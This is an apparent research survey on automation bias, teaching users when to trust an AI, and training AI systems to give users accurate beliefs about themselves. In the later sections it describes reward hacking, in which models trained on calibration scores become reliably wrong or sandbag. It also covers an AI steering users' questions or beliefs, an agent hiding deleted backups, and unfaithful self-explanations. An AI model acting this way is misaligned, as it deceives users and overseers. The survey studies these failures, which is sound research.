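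Doctors may also gain less from AI than they could. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial with 50 physicians, some of whom could use a language model alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model may have distrusted its good answers, or asked it worse questions than the researchers did.

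Other trials suggest that doctors can use a language model without accepting everything it produces. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with a model called AMIE and reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They caught most of the fabrications, and their assessments contained fewer errors with the model than without it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This is evidence against blind copying, but the notes would also be hard to tell apart if physicians had ignored the chatbot.

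### Who is more affected, and when

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not report the bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, so checking the AI's output lowers their earnings and brings them little benefit.

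Expertise does not reliably protect people from automation bias, as the radiologists show, but it seems to help them recognize bad suggestions. Experienced radiologists did about as well as their junior colleagues when the AI's suggestion was right and more than twice as well when it was wrong. If they had merely ignored the AI more often, they should have lost some of the benefit of its good suggestions. Presumably they could see when a suggestion didn't fit the image. Among the pathologists, those with more professional experience and more confidence in their unaided judgments also relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more.

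*Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. In another simulation, researchers told some people about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system, and these people did better than those who received no such instruction. Neither intervention includes information about how often the system fails, but both may work by making people look more carefully, which helps even if their beliefs about its reliability stay the same.

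## Teaching people to predict an AI

Warning people about automation bias can make them check an AI's work more carefully, but it doesn't teach them where mistakes are likely, which would let them save their effort for the cases that need it. Changing what people believe about an AI seems easy. In one study, two opposite videos led people to judge a self-driving car differently, and in another, a chart of a chatbot's traits may have raised users' trust in it. But neither study tested whether people could predict the AI better afterwards.

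### Practice with feedback

Some AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and these scores are often too high or too low. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. They found out immediately whether their judgment was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could beat chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

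The AI was right half the time for everyone. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of confidence score.

| Confidence scores | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (low scores for right answers) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the chance the person gives it of being right, then

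log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Each logarithm is a log-odds, which is 0 for a probability of 50%, positive above that and negative below it. The number *b* is the person's baseline trust, and *w* is how strongly they respond to the score. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value.

Suppose the overconfident AI reports 60% confidence, a log-odds of 0.41. At the start, the average participant had a *b* of 0.62 and a *w* of about 0.55, which gives 0.62 + 0.55 × 0.41 = 0.84, or a 70% chance that the AI is right. By the end, *b* had fallen to −1.9 and *w* had risen to about 2.8, so the same score gives −1.9 + 2.8 × 0.41 = −0.75, or a 32% chance.

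The formula also describes how one mistake changes a belief. If someone gives the AI a 70% chance of being right and it is wrong, the error is 0.7. In this group, *b* then fell by 0.46 times the error, or 0.32, which lowers the chance they would give the AI at its next 60% score to about 63%.

Even 32% is far too high. Given how the researchers generated the scores, the overconfident AI was right only about 1% of the time when it reported 60%. Participants never stated a probability, and the researchers inferred *v* from how often they judged the AI to be right. The 32% therefore means that participants still accepted about a third of these answers.

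Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people got at most 60% of their judgments right over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each other group. That 44% had mostly stopped responding to the scores but had not learned to reverse them.

Outside the laboratory, users seldom get immediate feedback on every answer, and an AI's confidence may not be consistently too high or too low. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles, see advice from a simulated AI labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and then decide whether to change their answers. In eight puzzles, the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice. In seven others, the labels were misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. People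 could not have fixed this by adjusting every label in the same direction, because the AI was overconfident on some puzzles and underconfident on others.

### Lessons about where an AI fails

Developers can teach users about an AI's weak spots rather than leave users to discover them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built lessons from records of when people used an AI's answers and how well those people did alone. An algorithm finds groups of similar cases where people would do better if they changed their habits of using the AI, and a language model describes each group in words, such as "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night". In each lesson, the learner tries one case and finds out whether they and the AI were right. The learner then sees the description, more examples, and advice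 to use or ignore the AI in such cases.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on people looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs, with about 50 people in each group. People who used the AI without lessons were right 77.2% of the time, slightly less often than people without the AI (78.5%) or the AI alone (79.0%). People who used the AI with lessons were right 82.6% of the time, significantly more often than those who used it without them (*p* = 0.042). Both groups that used the AI had read a card listing its accuracy on various kinds of image, so the lessons helped beyond what those statistics provided.

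It is less clear how much the content of the lessons mattered. Another group practised on cases that an older method had selected and got feedback but no descriptions. They scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the content of their lessons mattered, and not just the practice. But the 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of lesson could also be due to chance.

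On a set of multiple-choice questions, people with the AI scored about 75% whether or not they had taken the lessons. The AI was about 20 points more accurate than people on these questions, so there may have been less to gain from learning when to overrule it.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, put the information next to the AI's answer instead. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Each person judged 30 items, and most had help from a simulated AI that was usually right on 20 of them and usually wrong on the other 10. For those 10, some people also saw a note about the AI's record, for example that it confused two kinds of woodpecker 80% of the time.

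People with the AI and the notes did better than people with no AI on the reviews and the birds. They did not do significantly better than people with the AI alone on any of the three tasks, so the overall benefit of the notes is uncertain. The clearest gain was on the woodpeckers. The AI's suggestions alone had made people worse at telling them apart, and the notes reversed that effect.

The AI was right about only one in five reviews that had more than three exclamation marks. Since every review was either genuine or fake, participants could have been right four times out of five by reversing the AI's answer. Yet notes warning them about the AI's low accuracy on these reviews did not significantly improve their own. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Many people had the same trouble with reversed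 confidence scores. An instruction to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than a percentage.

The notes also seemed to make people rely more on the AI for items without a note. This helped in the experiment, because the AI was right on 19 of those 20 items. With a real system, the absence of a warning is a good reason to rely on the AI only if the developer has found most of its weak spots. Otherwise, it can lead people to make errors of omission.

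### Knowing how an AI works

Explaining how an AI works may not help people find its mistakes. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools wrote a cover letter using an assistant that suggested sentences. Half first watched a four-minute video about how to use it. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model generates the suggestions and how the program filters them. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

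People who saw the longer video knew more about the assistant, but their letters contained more errors. About 23% of the suggestions they accepted had a planted mistake, compared with 15% for the other group. The researchers suggest overtrust may be the reason, since people who feel they understand a system may rely on it more.

The evidence that the explanation did harm is weak. The difference between 23% and 15% could be due to chance (*p* = 0.084). The difference in accepted mistakes per word of the letter was significant (*p* = 0.015), but not after the researchers adjusted for native language (*p* = 0.073). Of the people who saw the longer video, 42% were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others, and this could also affect how many errors were in the letters. In a pilot with eight people, those who saw the longer video accepted fewer mistakes (11% compared with 22%).

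The safer conclusion is that the longer video did not help. It explained where suggestions come from, but not which ones would contain a mistake. The traffic-light lessons instead taught people when to use the AI, without explaining how it worked.

### Finding the smallest correction

Sometimes a user needs to understand one particular plan, which is sensible but looks strange because the user's model of the agent is false. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) explain such a plan by searching for the smallest set of true corrections that makes it the best plan in the user's revised model. This spares the user a full list of the model's errors, most of which might be irrelevant. They call the method model reconciliation, and *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses it as a definition of explanation.

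Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To move a block, it plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. Its user thinks it can drive in any posture, so tucking the arm seems unnecessary. The user also doesn't know that tucking the arm automatically lowers the torso. The table shows what happens when the robot corrects some of these beliefs, assuming the best plan is the one with the fewest actions.

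| What the robot tells the user | Best plan in the user's revised model | Does the robot's plan make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, drive, put down | No, it has an extra step |
| Driving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck arm, drive, put down | Yes |
| Driving requires a lowered torso | Pick up, lower torso, drive, put down | No, the torso seems to be up |
| Driving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Pick up, tuck arm, lower torso, drive, put down | No, a step seems to be missing |
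| Driving requires a tucked arm, and tucking the arm lowers the torso | Pick up, tuck arm, drive, put down | Yes |

The smallest explanation is therefore that driving requires a tucked arm. But if the user later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan stops making sense, because they still don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction to the user's model can invalidate it. For its explanation to be monotonic, the robot would also have to say that tucking its arm lowers its torso.

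A minimal explanation also leaves the user with other false beliefs. Someone who has learned only about the arm can understand this plan but may still try to drive the robot with its torso raised. A plan may have several equally short explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some more than others, even when they are equivalent in theory.

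In a follow-up study, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) had 27 people play the commander of a search-and-rescue robot. The commander's map was out of date because rubble had blocked some paths and new ones had opened. Players earned 50 points for correctly saying whether the robot's route was the best one and lost 20 for a wrong answer. They could give up 5 points to get an explanation, which took the form of changes to their map. Most people who asked for an explanation answered correctly. They could often have been right just by assuming that any route with an explanation was the best one, but people also did well when the explanation showed only that the route was passable.

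The method assumes that the agent knows the user's model and that the user can work out the best plan from it. The second assumption looks doubtful even in this simple game. Players still paid for an explanation about a third of the time when the robot's route was the best one on their own map.

### When explanations and reflection help

Other explanations give reasons for an answer instead of correcting the user's model of the agent. Cabrera and colleagues cite several studies in which such explanations made people rely on an AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that checking an answer against its explanation may take too much effort, or that the explanation may lack the information a person needs to check the answer.

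An explanation can change how much effort it takes to check an AI's answer or how often people expect the AI to be wrong. If it points to the sentence in a document that contains the answer, it makes checking easier, so people have more reason to check. If it only sounds competent, it may lead people to expect so few errors that even a quick check seems like a waste, and overreliance increases.

Explanations can also make people rely on an AI too little. Fregosi and colleagues cite research in which incoherent or irrelevant explanations led people to reject correct advice.

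An explanation may be most useful when it shows that the AI is unsure. On the multiple-choice questions that Mozannar and colleagues used, the AI sometimes explained that a question did not contain enough information to answer it. They think this told people when to look for the answer themselves, which could be another reason the lessons added nothing. But everyone who saw the AI's answers also saw its explanations, so the experiment can't show what the explanations contributed.

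Designers can also force people to reflect, for example by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Everyone in the logic puzzle experiment did this, and some still abandoned correct answers for wrong ones. The researchers' measure of this tendency was about three times as high when the AI was confident in its wrong answer (0.46) as when it was not (0.14). Committing first therefore did not eliminate overreliance, but the study can't show whether overreliance was reduced, because nobody saw the advice first. The puzzles were also hard. People in a pilot study solved only about 26% without help, and someone who is mostly guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer.

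Making people do more work can backfire. In the greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who had to correct every error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. Extra work is more likely to help if people must do it before they decide whether the AI is right than if they must do it only when they find a mistake.

### When the AI changes

People learn about a particular version of an AI through lessons and practice, but developers keep releasing new versions. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, shows that an update can improve an AI and still make its users perform worse. In the paper's example, a doctor has learned over a year that an AI gives good advice about elderly patients.

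Suppose half the doctor's patients are elderly, and the doctor is right 85% of the time without the AI (all the numbers are invented). The doctor follows the AI for elderly patients and ignores it for everyone else.

| Situation | AI's accuracy, elderly patients | AI's accuracy, other patients | Accuracy of the doctor's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 95% | 60% | (95 + 85)/2 = 90% |
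| After the update, same habit | 80% | 97% | (80 + 85)/2 = 82.5% |
| After the update, new habit | 80% | 97% | (85 + 97)/2 = 91% |

The update raises the AI's own accuracy from 77.5% to 88.5%, but the doctor makes worse decisions until they learn to use it for the other patients instead.

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it fits the expectations that users have formed from experience. In user studies, they found that less compatible updates can make people and the AI perform worse together, even when the AI itself improves. Developers can add a term to the training objective that favours compatibility, but this usually reduces accuracy. Martinez, Gal and colleagues reduced that loss of accuracy in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) by tailoring the objective to individual users. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average,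 and by up to 300% for some people.

Cabrera and colleagues recommend that developers publish new descriptions of an AI's behaviour with each update. *From Use to Oversight* likewise favours brief explanations during use over a single lesson at the start. Neither study tested whether its recommendation keeps users' beliefs about the AI up to date.

People may need a long time to recover from a period when an AI misleads them. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score, and bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right. The scores were a reasonable guide throughout for one group, while another group saw five confident wrong answers after the first ten questions before the AI returned to normal.

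| Last 20 questions | Average bet | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading answers | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| Five confident wrong answers earlier | 5.3 cents | 90% |

By the end, people who had seen the five errors could judge the AI almost as well as the others, but they still bet less. If a bet wins or loses the amount staked, someone who is right 90% of the time should bet the full 10 cents, for an average gain of 8 cents. Both groups were therefore too cautious, and the errors made this worse. Correct answers given with low confidence also lowered people's bets, but less than the errors did.

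The distrust spread to other subjects. When the AI was confidently wrong only about maths or only about trivia, average bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Some lasting caution was reasonable, since the AI had become unreliable without warning and participants had no assurance that it wouldn't happen again. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not test whether telling people about the fault and its repair would restore trust sooner.

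## Rewarding an AI for accurate beliefs in its users

Lessons for users about an AI can go out of date with its next update. Developers could instead train each version of the AI to leave its users with accurate beliefs about it. Approval is a poor training signal for this because people often approve most when they overrate the AI. Developers would need to reward the AI most when a user's beliefs about it match the facts.

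### Scoring a belief

A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. A common one is the squared error, also called the Brier score. If a reader gives an AI's answer a probability *q* of being right, the error is (1 − *q*)² when the answer is right and *q*² when it is wrong. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the expected error is lowest when *q* is 0.7.

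- A reader who believes 95% has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.2725.
- A reader who believes 70% has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Suppose training reduces the squared difference between the reader's confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability *p* and the reader's confidence is *q*, the expected error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so when the AI has a 70% chance of being right, training favours answers that leave the reader 70% confident.

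Now suppose the readers rate each answer by how likely it seems to be right. The ratings are 0.95 and 0.70, so training on approval favours the false belief.

The squared error also rewards an AI for helping readers tell its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 45% on the other half, for an average of 70%. A reader who expects 70% throughout is well calibrated and has an error of 0.21. If the AI's wording shows which half each answer belongs to, the error falls to (0.0475 + 0.2475)/2 = 0.1475.

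Another way to make approval a better reward is to delay it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained one shopping assistant on ratings a language model gave straight after a conversation, and another on ratings it gave after a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the feature the customer needed. In a study with 200 people, the two assistants got almost the same rating straight after the conversation, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once people learned whether the product met their needs, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Regret rates, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, were 64% for the first assistant and 23% for the second.

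This is a large improvement, but it rewards good outcomes rather than accurate beliefs. A customer who expected too much and happened to get a suitable product would still be satisfied.

### Predicting what an AI will do

Users also need to predict behaviour that isn't simply right or wrong, such as whether an agent will ask before deleting a file. The log score handles any number of possible actions. The loss is −log₂ of the probability that the person gave to the action the AI took. If *P*(*a*) is how often the AI takes action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) is the person's forecast, the expected loss is

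−Σ *P*(*a*) log₂ *Q*(*a*) = −Σ *P*(*a*) log₂ *P*(*a*) + Σ *P*(*a*) log₂ (*P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*)).

The two sides are equal because the log₂ *P*(*a*) terms on the right cancel. The first sum on the right is the entropy of the AI's behaviour, which measures how unpredictable the behaviour is even to someone who knows the AI's habits exactly. The last sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the behaviour and the forecast. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match.

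Suppose an agent asks before 80% of its file deletions, but its user expects it to ask before 95% of them. The table shows three ways to reduce the loss.

| Change | Agent asks | User expects | Unpredictability | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 95% | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| The user learns the true rate | 80% | 80% | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| The agent acts as the user expects | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
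| The agent never asks, and the user knows it | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Informing the user brings the smallest improvement. The agent gets a perfect score by becoming so simple that it never asks, which is the worst behaviour in the table. Making the agent act as the user expects helps here, but if the user had expected it to skip security checks, the same training would teach it to skip them.

Changing a model's behaviour does make it easier to predict in practice. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model's behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour to match. A predictor that never saw the descriptions improved from 73.0% to 78.5% accuracy when the training changed the behaviour, but its accuracy was 73.2% when the training changed only the descriptions.

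A developer who wants only to correct people's beliefs can hold the behaviour fixed, for example by freezing the model that acts and training a separate copy to describe it. The developer records what the frozen model does in a range of situations, shows people the description, and scores their forecasts against the recordings. Since *P* and its unpredictability cannot change, the loss falls only if people's forecasts become more accurate. If people learn from the description that the agent often deletes files without asking, the developer can fix that in separate training that rewards good behaviour.

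### Reliably wrong

Leaving behaviour free is dangerous when an AI answers questions, because the squared error is zero if every answer is wrong and the reader knows it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that training can lead to this. They trained small language models to give an answer and a confidence level, using various rewards. When the reward was only the squared error or only the log score, a model with 3 billion parameters ended up with an accuracy below 0.1% on all four sets of questions. When rewarded for correctness alone, the same model solved 95% of the easy problems in one set of maths questions. In some cases where the reward allowed this, a model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

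*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by adding one point for a correct answer and subtracting the squared error in the model's stated confidence. If that confidence is accurate, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², where *p* is the model's chance of being right. This reward rises with *p*, so the model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose.

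The relative weight of correctness and squared error matters. If the squared error counts double, the expected reward is *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is below one half. The model then does better to give a wrong answer with no confidence, which gets a reward of 0. Tan and colleagues tested this weighting on questions with some of the source material removed. Compared with training for correctness alone, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard ones, so the model had mostly stopped trying to be correct where it was likely to fail.

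Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with the balanced reward had a calibration error of 0.03 on the kind of questions it had trained on, compared with 0.37 for a model trained for correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On other kinds of questions, the model trained with the balanced reward still had an error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the other model.

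These methods score the confidence that a model states, which may differ from the confidence that a reader forms. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised readers' confidence, so an AI could state 60% and then argue at such length that the reader ends up 90% confident.

### Training on a reader's forecasts

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) scored the reader instead. They wanted a model to write paragraphs that let people make calibrated forecasts, and they started with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023.

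Band and colleagues first taught the small model to express doubt. They had it write many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model merged these into one. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% gave another, the merged paragraph stated confidence levels to match. They then trained the small model on the merged paragraphs.

The model then underwent reinforcement learning. It wrote a paragraph on a topic, and a simulated reader used the paragraph to forecast the answer to a related trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader assigned to the correct answer. A paragraph that left the reader 60% sure of the right answer got a higher reward than one that left the reader 95% sure of a wrong answer.

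The reader forecasts the answer to the question, not whether the AI is right. This removes the incentive to be reliably wrong, because a false paragraph rarely helps anyone find the true answer. But the forecast still depends on the reader's model of the AI, since the reader has to judge how much to believe each claim.

Band and colleagues compared their model with a version of Llama trained to be factual. Readers of their model's paragraphs were much better calibrated and at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on questions about science and medicine, which the training had not covered. Readers were about as well calibrated as those who read paragraphs from GPT-4, a far more knowledgeable model. However, Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, and many of the confidence statements were plain percentages, which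 are easy to interpret.

The training also changed what the model claimed. When writing biographies, it made a larger share of true claims than the factual version did. Band and colleagues attribute a similar gain in an earlier stage of their training to less precise claims. "He worked in motor racing" is more likely to be true than a claim that names a team and a year. Vague claims are easy to forecast, but they may not tell readers what they need to know.

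Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained a model on whether a listener would accept its answers. A speaker model answered each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times. A listener model saw each response with the answer itself blanked out, so that it had to judge by the tone and the details. The researchers then trained the speaker to prefer some results to others, in this order:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
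2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

This is not a proper scoring rule, because it depends only on whether the listener's confidence passes a threshold. An answer that leaves the listener 70% sure scores the same as one that leaves them 99% sure.

Five people then judged answers to about 80 questions that they could not answer themselves. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, but almost the same number of right answers (31 and 30). The drop in accepted wrong answers was statistically significant, though the sample was small. The researchers presented the answers as coming from a teammate in a trivia game, so the test shows that people could read the new cues but is weaker evidence of what they believe about an AI.

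Some of the improvement probably came from the model declining to answer. In a larger automated test, it declined 25% of questions, up from 1%. When it was right, it often sounded more certain, sometimes to the point of rudeness. For example, it claimed 100% confidence and added "Duh" when it correctly answered a question about the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Including a listener in the reward does not guarantee accurate beliefs. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) describes a successor method in which a model explains which of two images people will prefer. Half the reward for content depends on a second model, the listener, which reads the explanation without the final answer. That half is the probability the listener gives to the correct image minus 0.5, or zero if the result is negative.

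Suppose the evidence gives image A a 70% chance of being the right one. An explanation that makes the listener 70% sure of A has an expected listener reward of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. One that makes the listener completely sure has an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The reward pushes the model to find the right answer, but also to make the listener too confident.

### Simulated readers

Reinforcement learning needs far more forecasts than people can easily provide, so all these methods use simulated readers for training. The AI then learns to inform simulated readers, who may react differently from real people.

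*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compares language models with 50 people from an earlier study. In that study, people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The table shows how often the people and the models relied on answers to questions about law.

| Who decided | Confident wording | Moderately confident wording | Doubtful wording |
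|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.3% | 49.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.8% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 85.8% | 87.8% | 69.3% |

An AI trained to inform Phi would learn that doubtful wording barely discourages a reader. Larger models did better with a different method, but even the best of them differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. These are all fairly old open models, and nobody had trained them to imitate readers, whereas Band and colleagues had trained theirs to do so.

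Words for probability cause a similar problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that language models take such words to mean higher probabilities than people do, with the largest difference for "possible". Suppose a simulated reader takes "possible" to mean 60% and people take it to mean 40% (invented numbers). Training would teach the AI to use "possible" for claims that are right 60% of the time, and people would then trust those claims too little. Percentages avoid this but make the text somewhat harder to read.

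An explanation's effect also depends on the reader's ability. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their own unusual behaviour, and five other models used the explanations to predict what would change that behaviour. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. They helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones, which predicted better from the transcript alone. A developer who tested the explanations only on a weak reader would have concluded that the training had worked.

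A strong reader can also predict well without using the explanation, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines. Comparing the reader's forecasts with and without the explanation shows how much the explanation contributed. This comparison doesn't show whether a person would benefit as much, so developers still need to test the trained AI with human readers.

Simulated users in longer conversations often agree with a model's mistakes, and *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a model can learn to exploit this during training. It proposes first training the simulated users to behave more like real ones.

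### Changing the questions or the outcome

Even with real readers, an AI can improve its score by influencing which questions they forecast. Suppose half of a user's questions are easy ones that the AI gets right 95% of the time, and the rest are harder ones that it gets right 70% of the time. If the user's forecasts match these rates, the average squared error is (0.0475 + 0.21)/2 ≈ 0.129. If the AI steers the conversation so that 90% of the questions are easy, the error falls to about 0.064. The user's beliefs are no more accurate than before, and the user has mostly stopped asking about what they wanted to know.

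*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes this incentive in systems that recommend content. Such a system can perform better by predicting its users better or by changing who uses it and what they like. In a simulation, one training method led to faster and larger changes in users' interests for the same performance. A developer can reduce the incentive by choosing the questions in advance, without regard to what the AI says.

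A forecast can also change the event it is about. Suppose a user helps an agent more when they expect it to succeed, so its chance of success is 10% plus 0.8 times the chance the user gives it. The only accurate belief is then 50%, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If the agent convinces the user that success is certain, it succeeds 90% of the time, and the expected error falls to 0.10. Convincing the user that failure is certain gives the same error, because the agent then fails 90% of the time. Training the agent to minimize this error would therefore reward it for convincing the user of either extreme instead of the truth.

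Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that the best-scoring forecast is generally inaccurate when forecasts influence outcomes. In their simulations, it was often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. If there are only two possible outcomes and the influence is limited, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as one likes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs rules for two outcomes that remove the incentive to manipulate. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that their guarantee of near-accuracy is impossible with three or more outcomes, and an agent usually has many more than two possible actions.

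Scoring forecasts against recordings of a frozen model avoids this problem, because the person's beliefs can't change recorded behavior. However, the agent may not behave as it did in the recordings once its users have read the description and started to treat it differently.

### Outcomes that nobody can check

A scoring rule compares a reader's beliefs with a record of what happened, so if people make that record, their mistakes affect the score. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, but evaluators miss half of its errors and record it as right 85% of the time. Measured against their records, a reader who believes the AI is right 85% of the time has an expected squared error of 0.1275, while a reader who correctly believes 70% has one of 0.15. Training therefore favours the false belief, even though the scoring rule is proper.

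Christiano has described two ways an AI might learn to answer questions from this kind of data. It could translate what it knows into terms that people understand, or it could work out what people would conclude from the evidence they can see, and say that. If a camera shows a cat in a room, both methods normally give the same answer. If someone has hacked the camera and the room is empty, an AI using the first method would say there is no cat, while an AI using the second would say there is one.

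Training examples in which people can see what happened do not distinguish answering truthfully from answering as a person would, and examples in which the evidence has fooled people favour the latter. Christiano also argues, tentatively, that answering as a person would may be easier to learn. It requires a model of how people draw conclusions from evidence, whereas answering truthfully requires translating between two ways of describing the world, which could be very complicated.

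The same choice arises when an AI describes its own behaviour. Suppose an agent deletes some backups and the log doesn't show it. If the agent tells the user that the backups are safe, the user's belief is false but matches every record the developer has, so the agent's description gets a good score and an accurate one would get a bad score.

Developers can add examples where they know more than the evaluator, for instance by deleting a backup themselves and hiding the log entry. A truthful answer then scores higher. Christiano suggests using AI helpers to gather more evidence, but doubts that this would always work against an AI that can interfere with the sensors. For events that developers can neither stage nor check, the score doesn't show which of the two methods the AI has learned.

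## Training an AI's descriptions of itself to match its behaviour

An AI can give a convincing but wrong description of its own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, researchers asked the model Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and in its written reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

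A reader who believed the model's reasoning would have expected the model to pick the show wherever it appeared. Researchers can therefore test a self-description by checking the predictions it leads to, without knowing what happened inside the model. They can also train a model by rewarding descriptions that lead to correct predictions.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

In the basic test, an observer sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts how the model will answer a related question. The observer does this once without the model's explanation and once with it. Simulatability is how well the observer can predict the model's answers, and the explanation's score is how much it improves those predictions.

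A small improvement means more when the observer has few mistakes left to correct. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the improvement by the largest one possible. If *A*₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ the accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

Suppose an observer gets 80 of 100 predictions right without explanations and 86 right with them. The NSG is (0.86 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.3, so the explanations fixed a net 30% of the wrong predictions. For example, they could have corrected ten wrong predictions and spoiled four right ones. A negative NSG means that the explanations spoiled more predictions than they corrected.

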